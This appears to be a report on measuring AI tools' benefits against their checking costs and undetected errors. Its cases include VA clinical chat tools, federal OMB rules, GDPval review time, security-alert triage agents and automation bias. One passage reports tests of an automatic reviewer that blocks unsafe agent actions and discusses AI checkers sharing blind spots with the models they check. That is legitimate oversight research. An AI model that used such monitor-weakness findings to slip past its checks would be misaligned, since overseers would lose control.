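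None of this applied to the chat tools, because the VA had not classed them as high-impact, yet staff were using them for much the same job. The inspectors judged 79 of the 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and 6 for other purposes. These proportions may not hold for all use, because staff chose which prompts to share.

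VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as a medical record entry based on a transcript. One leader said federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That fairly describes one part of the guidance, but the guidance also calls for safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

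The VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the chat tools for care, so the inspectors had to rely on activity in two online discussion groups, one of which had 10,997 active users over 90 days. No one could tell afterwards which medical records a chat tool had helped write. If a false sentence in a note harmed a patient, investigators could not search for other notes from the same prompt.

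The department's patient-safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. The absence of reports is very weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and staff often cannot know that AI played a part. In 2025 the patient-safety center had asked for AI to be added to the list of causes, but no decision followed.

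The inspectors gave no figure for the time that either kind of tool saved. The nearest figure in the British trials is the Work and Pensions estimate that a related Copilot product saved 9 minutes a day on meeting notes. On risk, the inspectors cite a study by Asgari and colleagues that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent in AI-written clinical documentation. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Of the hallucinations in the study, 44 percent were serious enough that they might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

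If that rate applies to each sentence, a clinician who produces ten 20-sentence notes a day would have to catch a little over one serious false statement a day. The VA's tools may do better or worse than the ones in the study. Saving nine minutes a day comes to about 33 hours over 220 working days, which is easy to put in a business case, but the VA could not have quantified the errors.

The inspectors did not test the tools' output or document any harm to a patient, so the case does not show how often the notes were wrong. The health system has accepted the findings, one only in principle. It plans to write rules for the clinical use of chat tools, with testing and monitoring, by April 2027. The patient-safety center now has a seat on a committee that assesses AI and is working to add an AI category to the reporting system.

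### What the White House budget office asks of agencies

The federal guidance behind the VA's decision comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They replaced two memoranda from the Biden administration.

Under memo M-25-21, OMB requires agencies to identify high-impact uses of AI and apply the safeguards that the VA applied to its scribe. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for example on health and safety. Agencies can waive a safeguard but must disclose the waiver publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. They had until April 2026 to comply. Basing the test on use is sensible, but someone has to find out how the AI is being used. An agency that lists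 a chat tool once, as a general office product, may miss that clinicians write notes with it.

The requirements on the return from AI are looser. A White House fact sheet (2025) lists an "AI adoption maturity assessment", which agencies must produce to track their progress and needs. It also gives each agency's chief AI officer the role of advising on AI spending. An agency can use such an assessment to see how far it has adopted AI, but it also needs to know what it gained.

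According to MeriTalk's summary, M-25-22 asks agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI at reasonable cost, and to decide early whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. Buying teams must include legal, technical, privacy and procurement staff, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. Agencies should also share what they learn through an online repository. GAO found in April 2026 that the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, along with the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting such lessons. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this. Until they do, a buyer who works out a good test requirement for one contract has no regular way to pass it on for use in the next.

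Both memoranda were still the standard when GAO and the VA's watchdog reported in 2026, but OMB had added to them in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. This guidance requires new terms in contracts for language models and a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Vendors must also supply scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The scores give buyers some information about quality, although a score on a general test may not carry over to the buyer's own work.

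Some agencies have meanwhile made the safeguards easier to avoid. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-scrutiny category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In October Homeland Security authorized its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

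The most quoted federal figure is still a count of AI uses. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), an article from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, gives 3,611 for 2025, up 106 percent from 1,757 a year earlier. Rogelberg reports much the same total as a 70 percent increase, which implies a starting figure of about 2,100. The article favors counting results instead. When Wisconsin used AI to speed up occupational licensing, the state issued 35 percent more licenses over two years than in any earlier two-year period. By one estimate, people earned $54 million in extra wages because they could start work sooner. Other factors may have contributed to the increase in licenses, but it measures something applicants wanted.

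GAO has not solved the problem for its own AI either. In its August 2026 strategy, GAO (2026) promises metrics for both outputs and outcomes before its 2027 update.

### What security teams track

Companies show a similar pattern. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners and 57 senior security executives for its 2026 report on AI. The share of practitioners whose organizations actively used AI in their security strategy rose from 50 to 78 percent in a year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. Nearly half of respondents said AI had saved time and money by reducing manual work.

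Fewer organizations track the AI's miss rate, the share of real threats it fails to flag. SANS warned that efficiency is "the easiest benefit to see and the easiest to overweight", because a system can cut analysts' workload sharply while missing a meaningful fraction of genuine threats. A team that tracks only workload might not discover these misses until an attack succeeds.

Respondents had reason to suspect such errors. Sixty-three percent of practitioners reported significant AI shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats, up from 45 percent in 2025, and two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year. Part of the rise probably comes from wider use, and the figures include only failures that somebody noticed. SANS sells training to the people it surveyed, so it has some interest in finding that they need more skill, but its point about measurement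 doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

Software logs every alert it closes but doesn't log the intrusions it misses. To estimate the miss rate, a team has to look for threats among the alerts the system marked as harmless, which uses up some of the time the system saved.

### Why the easy measure wins

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding what can be measured may do harm. In their multitask model, a person divides effort among several tasks, and an employer can base rewards only on results it can observe. If two tasks compete for the same effort, rewarding the measurable one discourages work on the other, because each hour spent on the other means giving up some of the reward.

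Suppose an official spends r hours a day getting colleagues to use an AI tool, which a dashboard counts, and c hours checking the tool's work, which nobody counts. The official gets 6 points of satisfaction from each hour of either task, and b extra points per hour of rollout because managers reward adoption. The effort costs

½r² + ½c² + ½rc

points. The last term makes each task more tiring the more the official does of the other. The official adds hours to each task until one more hour costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

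r + ½c = 6 + b

c + ½r = 6

With no extra reward, the official spends four hours on each task. The table shows what happens as the reward rises, if an hour of rollout is worth $100 to the agency and an hour of checking is worth either $300 or $150.

| Extra reward (b) | Rollout hours | Checking hours | Total value, checking worth $300 an hour | Total value, checking worth $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
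| 0 | 4 | 4 | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | $1,500 | $1,050 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | $1,400 | $1,100 |

The dashboard shows rollout doubling, and the official works ten hours a day instead of eight. But if checking is worth $300 an hour, the agency is $200 a day worse off, before it pays for the reward. Every two hours of extra rollout displace one hour of checking, so the reward pays off only when an hour of checking is worth less than $200. Checking may be worth far more than that in security-critical work, where one uncaught error can be very expensive.

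Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best with weak rewards, or none, when an important task cannot be measured. The employer can also split the job, rewarding the person who does the measurable work and paying a fixed salary to the person who checks it. In their model, pay depends less on noisy measures than on precise ones. Hegseth's strategy ties funding to both usage and mission impact. Usage can be measured precisely every day, while mission impact is slow to appear and hard to attribute to a tool, so managers under pressure to show results will probably rely on usage.

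The model would fail if the two tasks helped each other, for instance if careful checking led users to adopt a tool faster. It also does not prove that the strategy has led anyone at the Pentagon to check less, and published figures do not settle whether it has. Staff cuts can reduce checking even without a bonus for adoption. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture considered human review of AI no longer sustainable because of the cuts.

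### Where labor figures are good enough

Buyers have reasonable grounds for using labor figures. Software collects them at almost no cost. User counts are available within weeks, while a serious error in a medical record may not be discovered for years. Two offices can also compare hours saved even if they do different work.

Labor measures are easiest to defend as a screening tool. A tool that nobody uses saves no time, so a low user count is a good reason to cancel a contract early. Usage figures also help with planning. By June, fifty thousand people had signed up for GenAI.mil training and there was a waiting list, and the department needs to know how much computing power to buy. Labor figures are a fair way to choose between two products once the buyer has established that both are accurate enough.

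Labor measures are also adequate when mistakes do little harm and somebody will notice them anyway. Michael's simplest example was a job description, which a manager reads before posting. He stressed that the platform served "the average employee" and not troops in the field, and compared its rules to those for a web browser. For drafting job descriptions, hours saved are a sensible measure, and a formal risk assessment would probably cost more than it was worth.

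But tools move into other work, as the VA's did. Mazol said the Pentagon would also put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. A dashboard that counts users, which was a fair measure for office drafting, may then also cover intelligence analysis, where nobody may notice an error for months.

Measures are also comparable only if everyone counts the same thing, and GenAI.mil's officials did not agree on what a user was, when the count began or how many staff the department had. Glassman's typewriter comparison has a similar limit. A word processor speeds up typing but the writer still chooses every word, whereas a chatbot supplies the words and sometimes the facts, so a reader has to check them. Neither user counts nor drafting times include the time spent checking.

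## The cost of checking and redoing AI work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) adds checking time, which speed comparisons usually leave out. This OpenAI benchmark covers office work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, along with the documents, spreadsheets or slides they had produced. Another expert in the same occupation then compares the professional's version with an AI model's, without knowing which is which. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

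For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the professionals reported spending an average of 404 minutes on each one, worth $361 at median wages. Experts took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a deliverable.

### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

In the simplest version of the calculation, a person asks the AI for one attempt, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

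T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the time the person needs alone. In 2025 GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times as fast as the professionals, or in about 4.5 minutes each, and had a win rate of 39 percent. That gives

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The AI cuts a 404-minute job to 360 minutes, saving 44 minutes and making the work 1.12 times as fast. The cost advantage shrinks in the same way, from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times.

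Using the AI saves time only if T is smaller than H, which means

w > (M + R) / H

Because M is so small here, the break-even win rate is close to 109/404, or 27 percent. Below that rate, the person would finish sooner without the tool. The four OpenAI models in the 2025 results all fall on the expected side of this threshold.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup without review | Model time (min) | Expected rework (min) | Total with 109 min of review | Speedup with review and rework |
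|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 1.2 | 354 | 464 | 0.87x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 2.2 | 286 | 398 | 1.02x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 2.5 | 262 | 373 | 1.08x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 4.5 | 246 | 360 | 1.12x |

GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models, but it is the only one that makes the expert slower once checking and redoing are counted. The match with the 27 percent threshold confirms the algebra but isn't independent evidence, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the speedups from averages and did not time people through a full cycle of prompting, checking and redoing.

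Those averages probably make the AI look better than it is, because its win rate is highest on tasks of under two hours and falls as tasks get longer. If the AI always won a one-hour task and always lost a 12-hour task, its win rate would be 50 percent and the average task would take 6.5 hours, so the formula would predict 3.25 hours of rework per task. The actual average would be 6 hours. GPT-5's margin is only 44 minutes, so a modest error of this kind would turn its gain into a loss.

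The estimate of review time could be too high or too low. The graders were ranking two or more deliverables, which takes longer than reading one. But they also had a professional's finished version to compare with, which a reviewer at work doesn't have. The break-even win rate falls to 15 percent if a review takes 60 minutes and rises to 50 percent if it takes 200.

A person could also ask the AI to try again after each failure. With unlimited attempts, the expected time is (M + R) / w, which gives GPT-5 a speedup of 1.39 and GPT-4o one of 0.46. The break-even win rate is the same as before, so retrying increases the speedup for models above that rate and reduces it for models below it. This calculation assumes that a model's chance of success on a task stays the same after it fails. Patwardhan and colleagues think the chance goes up, since the person will correct the prompt. It could also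 go down, because the tasks that need a second attempt are the ones that are hard for the model.

### The newest win rates

Models have improved greatly since then. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals in 84.9 percent of comparisons in April, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 80.3 percent. By the same measure, the best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. Counting ties is reasonable, since nobody needs to redo work that is as good as an expert's.

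OpenAI did not publish a new working time or review time with the April result. If GPT-5's 4.5 minutes still held, the total would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404, or about 175 minutes, and the speedup would be 2.3. But later models may work longer on each task. In a statement quoted by the news site Briefly, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as experts, which would mean up to 37 minutes per task. At 37 minutes, the speedup would be just under 2. The 2.3 figure is the better guide to labor, because the person can do something else while the model runs.

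Doubling an expert's output is a large gain, and the 2025 figure of 1.12 should not be used for current systems. But review now takes more than 60 percent of the remaining time, and better models would do little to shorten it. Even with a perfect, instant model, the expert would spend 109 minutes reviewing each task, which caps the speedup at 404/109, or 3.7.

Newer scores don't fit the formula because they don't show how often a model would beat a person. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results from GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis adapted to rank models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On that scale, a judge would prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81 percent of the time. Newer models don't always do better on this kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6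 Astra about 45 points below Sol.

GDPval also doesn't test security work. Its prompts contain all the context a task needs, and GPT-5 did worse when they were cut to an average of 42 percent of their original length. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or conversations with other people, and investigating a suspected break-in may involve all four.

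Checking the work may also take much longer relative to doing it. A reviewer can judge a slide deck by looking at it, but has to repeat much of the search to confirm a report that no intruder is in the network. If the review takes 80 percent as long as the job, the AI has to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to save any time.

Scores can be much lower on a harder benchmark. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, and the best model scored 12 percent in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. The 12 percent can't replace w in the formula because it isn't a win rate against people, but it is a good reason not to assume that 85 percent applies to a security team.

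### How bad the failures were

A model can lose a comparison with work that is perfectly usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts gave these grades:

- Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar".
- About 23 percent were for work that the second expert thought better than the professional's.
- About 26 percent were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous.
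- Roughly 3 percent were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

If the person redid only the bad and catastrophic work, about 18 percent of all tasks would need redoing instead of 61 percent, and GPT-5's speedup would be about 2.2, nearly twice the published figure. The formula understates the AI's benefit by assuming the higher redo rate, and by leaving out the time that supervisors spend reviewing human work and the chance that the human's version is also bad.

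Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out a cost in the other direction, that of catastrophic mistakes, "which can be disproportionately expensive in some domains". The 3 percent of GPT-5's losses that were catastrophic make up about 1.8 percent of everything it produced, or one deliverable in 55. With rework limited to bad and catastrophic outputs, the AI saves about $210 a task. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the catastrophic outputs, that saving disappears when the ones they miss cost an average of about $115,000 each. A misdiagnosis or a network breach can cost more than that. Nobody graded the professionals' own work for catastrophic errors, so the figures don't show how much of this risk the AI introduced.

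### Why a firm might skip the checking

GPT-5's working time cost about 76 cents a task, so the $86 review cost more than a hundred times as much. Catalini and colleagues, who treat people's capacity to verify output as the scarce resource, build their theory on this kind of imbalance. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls far more slowly, if at all, because people think at a limited speed and may have to wait a long time to learn whether a decision was right. They sort work into four zones based on these two costs.

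| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because a person can check them in seconds. They place these in the Safe Industrial Zone. In the Human Artisan Zone, people still do the work, but others can easily judge it. In the Pure Tacit Zone, machines can't do the work and nobody can easily verify it. The Runaway Risk Zone, which they expect to grow, contains long, complicated jobs that an AI agent can do for almost nothing but that a person would need days to check.

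They also argue that deploying unverified AI in this zone becomes privately rational, meaning profitable for the firm even if it is bad for everyone else. The GPT-5 figures can illustrate this. Reviewing every output and redoing the bad ones costs about $151 a task, against 76 cents for using the output unread, and about 18 percent of the outputs are bad or catastrophic. Even if review catches all of them, it pays for itself only if the average bad output would do more than about $850 of harm. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm and its customers bear the rest, the firm will skip review until that average reaches about $8,500. Between the two amounts, skipping review saves the firm money but does more harm overall than it saves.

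Below $850, skipping the review makes sense for everyone. Catalini and colleagues are concerned with harm to outsiders, which they call a "Trojan Horse" externality. They want liability rules that make firms pay for that harm, which in this example would bring the $8,500 back toward $850. A security team whose errors damage its own network already bears much of the harm, so the argument applies less to it than to a vendor selling the tool under a contract that limits damages.

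The widening gap follows from the two cost curves, but the curves are assumptions. Plenty of evidence supports the rapid fall in the cost to automate, but it is much less certain that verification must stay expensive. GDPval's data can't settle that question because they include only one average review time, from 2025. Catalini and colleagues also predict that the supply of capable checkers will shrink as AI takes over the junior work that trains them, which would make verification even more expensive, but this prediction is also unconfirmed.

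### Can AI check AI?

If one model could reliably check another, verification would get cheaper along with the rest of the work, and most of the argument above would fail. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers create false confidence because they share blind spots with the systems they check.

Some checks clearly work. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before handing them in. It did so in 97 percent of runs, up from 15 percent. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 percent but was still 64 percent. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points, which equals about 20 minutes a task in the formula. Most of the formatting errors, though, were visible to anyone who opened the file.

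Judging the substance is harder. The researchers also trained an AI grader to compare deliverables, and it agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Choosing between two versions at random would produce about 50 percent agreement, so neither the AI grader nor a second expert is a dependable check on quality. The grader, which was built on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when it judged work by strong OpenAI models. This fits earlier findings that models tend to favor their own output, and it is some evidence for the shared blind spots that worry Catalini and colleagues.

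OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions, using computer tasks chosen to provoke unsafe behavior. With the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 22.0 to 4.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4 to 1.8 percent. The stronger model, Astra, failed less often without the reviewer than Sol did with it. The reviewer removed about four-fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. Perhaps the failures that remain in a good model are subtle ones that a reviewer is also likely to miss. One test of two models can't establish that, and Astra's rates are so low that chance may explain part of the difference.

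Checking a model's work is most useful when the checker's errors are unrelated to the model's. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and a checker misses 10 percent of those. Then 1 percent of all answers are wrong and go undetected. If another checker was trained on data similar to the model's and misses 60 percent of its errors, that figure rises to 6 percent. Both checkers may look equally good on a general test, so a buyer has to test a checker on the mistakes the buyer's own system makes.

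AI checkers can also raise the speedup above the 3.7 ceiling, but some inferior outputs then go out unread. At GPT-5.5's win rate, 151 of 1,000 GDPval outputs are worse than the expert's. Suppose an AI checker passes 250 outputs to people, including 101 of those 151, and the firm uses the other 750 unread. People spend 109 minutes on each of the 250 and redo the 101. The average falls to about 73 minutes a task, a speedup of 5.6, and 50 inferior outputs go out unread. If the severity grades for GPT-5 still applied, about 14 of the 50 would be bad or worse, including one or two catastrophic ones. This is an excellent trade-off for marketing copy. In a hospital, whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm the one or two catastrophic outputs could do.

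### Practice, sampling and automatic tests

Reviewers should get faster with practice. Patwardhan and colleagues expect this and say their formula therefore penalizes the AI too much, but they did not measure how much faster people became. Faster review matters more as models improve. If practice cut the review to 55 minutes, GPT-5's speedup would rise only from 1.12 to 1.32, but at GPT-5.5's win rate it would rise from 2.3 to about 3.4.

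The field evidence is less encouraging. Code reviewers in Chen and Stratton's study took longer once their firms had AI agents, though they may have had more difficult code to read. Reviewers who speed up may have become more skilled or may have stopped looking closely, and review times alone aren't enough to tell which.

Checking only a random tenth of the outputs cuts review time further, from 109 minutes a task to about 11. But errors in the other nine-tenths go uncorrected, so sampling is mainly a way to estimate how often the AI fails. It works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one catastrophic output at GPT-5's rate of 1.8 percent, a team must review about 165 deliverables, which takes 300 hours. At a rate of one in a thousand, it must review about 3,000, which takes 5,400 hours. A team that finds nothing dangerous in a few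 dozen outputs therefore still knows very little about how often dangerous ones occur.

Automatic tests are the strongest reply to Catalini and colleagues, because a test costs almost nothing to run once written. A program can check that every spreadsheet adds up or that every software patch blocks a known attack. But each test covers only what its author thought of, and the author's time is part of the cost of verification. Buyers should probably spend heavily on tests for work that they repeat thousands of times and can specify precisely. For a one-off judgment, such as whether an employee is stealing data, there may be nothing to test against until much later.

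### How much supervision people can give

In recent usage data, AI output is growing far faster than the time people have to read it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies how people use Codex, which has spread from coding to other office work. More than 10 percent of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

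At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much. These counts measure the amount of text, not the time spent checking it. But a researcher who spends as long as before reading AI output can give each page, on average, at most a fiftieth of the attention. Much of the text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so checking hasn't necessarily become careless.

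OpenAI's finance team used Codex to go through 24,771 tax forms, totaling 71,637 pages, and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours staff spent checking the results. Reading every page once, at a minute each, would take one person about 30 working weeks.

On the GDPval averages, an agent takes 37 minutes to finish a task and a person takes 109 minutes to review it. Three agents working an eight-hour day would finish about 39 deliverables, which would take 71 hours to review. One person can review four in a day, so someone who keeps three agents busy on tasks of this size would have to leave most of the work unread or have another machine check it.

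## Errors that nobody catches

An undetected error is a wrong output that passes every check and takes effect. For example, an AI system closes an alert about a real intrusion, and no analyst reviews the alert afterward.

### Base rates and miss rates

Suppose 100 of the team's 200,000 alerts a year come from real intrusions. That share, one in 2,000, is the base rate. The sorting process can raise a false alarm by escalating a harmless alert, or miss an intrusion by closing an alert that came from a real one. The miss rate is the share of real intrusions that the process misses, so the harmless alerts don't affect it.

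All the figures in this example are illustrative. The analysts miss 10 percent of intrusions when they work alone, and the AI-assisted process misses 14 percent.

| | Analysts alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts handled | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Intrusions caught | 90 | 86 |
| Intrusions missed | 10 | 14 |
| Accuracy, with no false alarms | 99.995% | 99.993% |

The four extra misses lower accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, which most dashboards would round away. A process that closed every alert without reading it would be 99.95 percent accurate.

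Accuracy could even rise if analysts alone wrongly escalate 1 percent of the harmless alerts and the AI-assisted process escalates 0.9 percent. The team would then have 200 fewer false alarms and four more misses. Accuracy would rise by about 0.1 percentage points even though the miss rate rose by two-fifths, because accuracy counts every error equally.

The extra misses don't require a bad AI system. The system in the example is a filter in front of the analysts, closing 180,000 alerts and passing on 20,000. The team catches an intrusion only if the system passes it on and an analyst then recognizes it:

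share caught = share the AI passes on × share the analysts recognize

If the AI closes just four or five of the 100 intrusions by mistake and the analysts still recognize 90 percent of those they see, the total caught falls to about 86. So even when the AI passes on 95 percent of intrusions, it and the analysts together catch fewer than the analysts would alone. To get back to 90, the analysts would have to recognize about 95 percent of the intrusions that reach them. They might manage it, since they have a tenth as many alerts to read, but the extra care would use up some of the 30,000 hours that the system saved.

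The team would have trouble finding the misses afterwards. They make up about one in 14,000 closed alerts, so a random sample of 1,000, which takes 167 hours to review, has a 7 percent chance of containing even one. A yearly count wouldn't reliably show the miss rate either, because a team with a true miss rate of 10 percent would miss 14 or more intrusions in about one year in eight by chance. Seeded tests, which plant known problems among the alerts, are one way to measure the miss rate despite these difficulties.

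### How often AI systems miss attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a benchmark from four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. An AI system starts from one alert, searches the logs for related activity, and either closes the alert or escalates it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 belonged to the attack. The researchers tried five ways of organizing the investigation, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best missed 40 percent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70 percent.

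The version that sent the fewest alerts to analysts (8.5 percent) missed 54 percent of the attack alerts. Going by its published error rates, it still classified about 90 percent of all alerts correctly, and at the security team's base rate its accuracy would be 99.7 percent. A buyer who looked only at workload and accuracy might well choose it.

Many of the misses followed a search that found nothing. One version closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one returned a record. An empty result shows only that one query matched nothing, but the systems often treated it as a reason to close the alert. They also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody may look at a closed alert again. Telling the model to review its own decision made matters worse. In one version, the review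 corrected 16 decisions and spoiled 79.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges. The system requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Its miss rate was 3.1 percent, and it sent 18.4 percent of alerts to analysts. A small open model in the same arrangement did nearly as well, which suggests the procedure mattered more than the model's strength.

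The 3.1 percent miss rate would probably be higher on a new network, because the researchers tested the design on the same alerts whose failures had inspired it. Two kinds of web-server error accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so the attack was also easy to isolate. A rule that escalated those errors would have missed only 2.2 percent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. On the other hand, the 40 to 70 percent miss rates came from a model that is now well out of date.

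The benchmark's 18 percent base rate also makes the system's escalations look more reliable than they would be in practice. About 95 percent of the alerts it escalated were real, because it wrongly escalated only 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. With the same error rates, the security team would get about 97 caught intrusions and 2,300 false alarms a year, so only 4 percent of the escalated alerts would be real.

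*SIR-Bench* (2026) gives a better result for AI. Its agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks, or 2.9 percent, and wrongly escalated about 27 percent of harmless cases. According to the paper, human analysts under time pressure miss 10 to 15 percent of attacks and wrongly escalate 20 to 30 percent of harmless cases. The human figures come from general operational data, not from people working the same cases, so the comparison is loose. It is still some evidence that a good agent can miss fewer attacks than people do, in which case using one may reduce risk.

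### Automation bias

Many buyers rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. A missed intrusion is usually an error of omission.

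The alert example shows why a reviewer's attention fades. If five of the AI's 180,000 closed alerts are real intrusions, one closure in 36,000 is wrong. An analyst who did nothing but recheck closed alerts, at 10 minutes each, would get through about 10,600 a year and come across a wrong one roughly every three and a half years. Until then, a quick glance always gives the same answer as a careful check, so it is reasonable for the reviewer to start skimming, but skimming leaves them unprepared for the wrong closure when it comes.

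The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI favorably.

The best test on security professionals comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in the result. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for speed and accuracy, with four times as many points for recognizing a malicious email as for a harmless one. One group worked without AI. Another saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent and a short explanation, along with a notice that about 95 percent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A third saw the emails in the order the agent had chosen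 but did not know that AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono invented some. Every queue included one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared, with a plausible explanation attached, and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged.

| | Saw the AI's verdict | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email the AI had wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
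| Agreed that a correctly cleared email was harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Recognized a malicious email the AI had flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Wrongly condemned a harmless email the AI had flagged | 54% | 48% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Seeing the agent's verdict made analysts better at leaving harmless mail alone, but nearly three times as likely to miss an attack that the agent had missed. They did not automatically accept its verdict when it flagged an email as an attack, so most of the bias came from emails it marked as safe.

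Bono concludes that people should not review cleared emails, because they mostly agree with the agent anyway. Microsoft's product works this way, and most of the productivity gain comes from skipping that review. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under pessimistic assumptions, including that the agent caught 80 percent of malicious emails.

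That arrangement is the same kind of filter as the alert system. The agent passes 80 percent of malicious emails on to analysts, who recognize 88 percent of those, so together they catch 70 percent, compared with 79 percent for analysts working alone. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the loss at 4 points, finds it statistically insignificant and infers that the gains don't reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss, and 4 points is outside the 3-point margin that the paper gives as an example of an acceptable change. Even biased reviewers caught 54 percent of the emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. If they had kept reviewing those emails, the total caught would have been about 81 percent. Whether the extra catches are worth the analysts' time depends on how much harm a successful attack does, which the trial didn't measure.

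Doctors show the same bias to varying degrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumor cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38 (about 7 percent of all assessments). Time pressure did not make them switch more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

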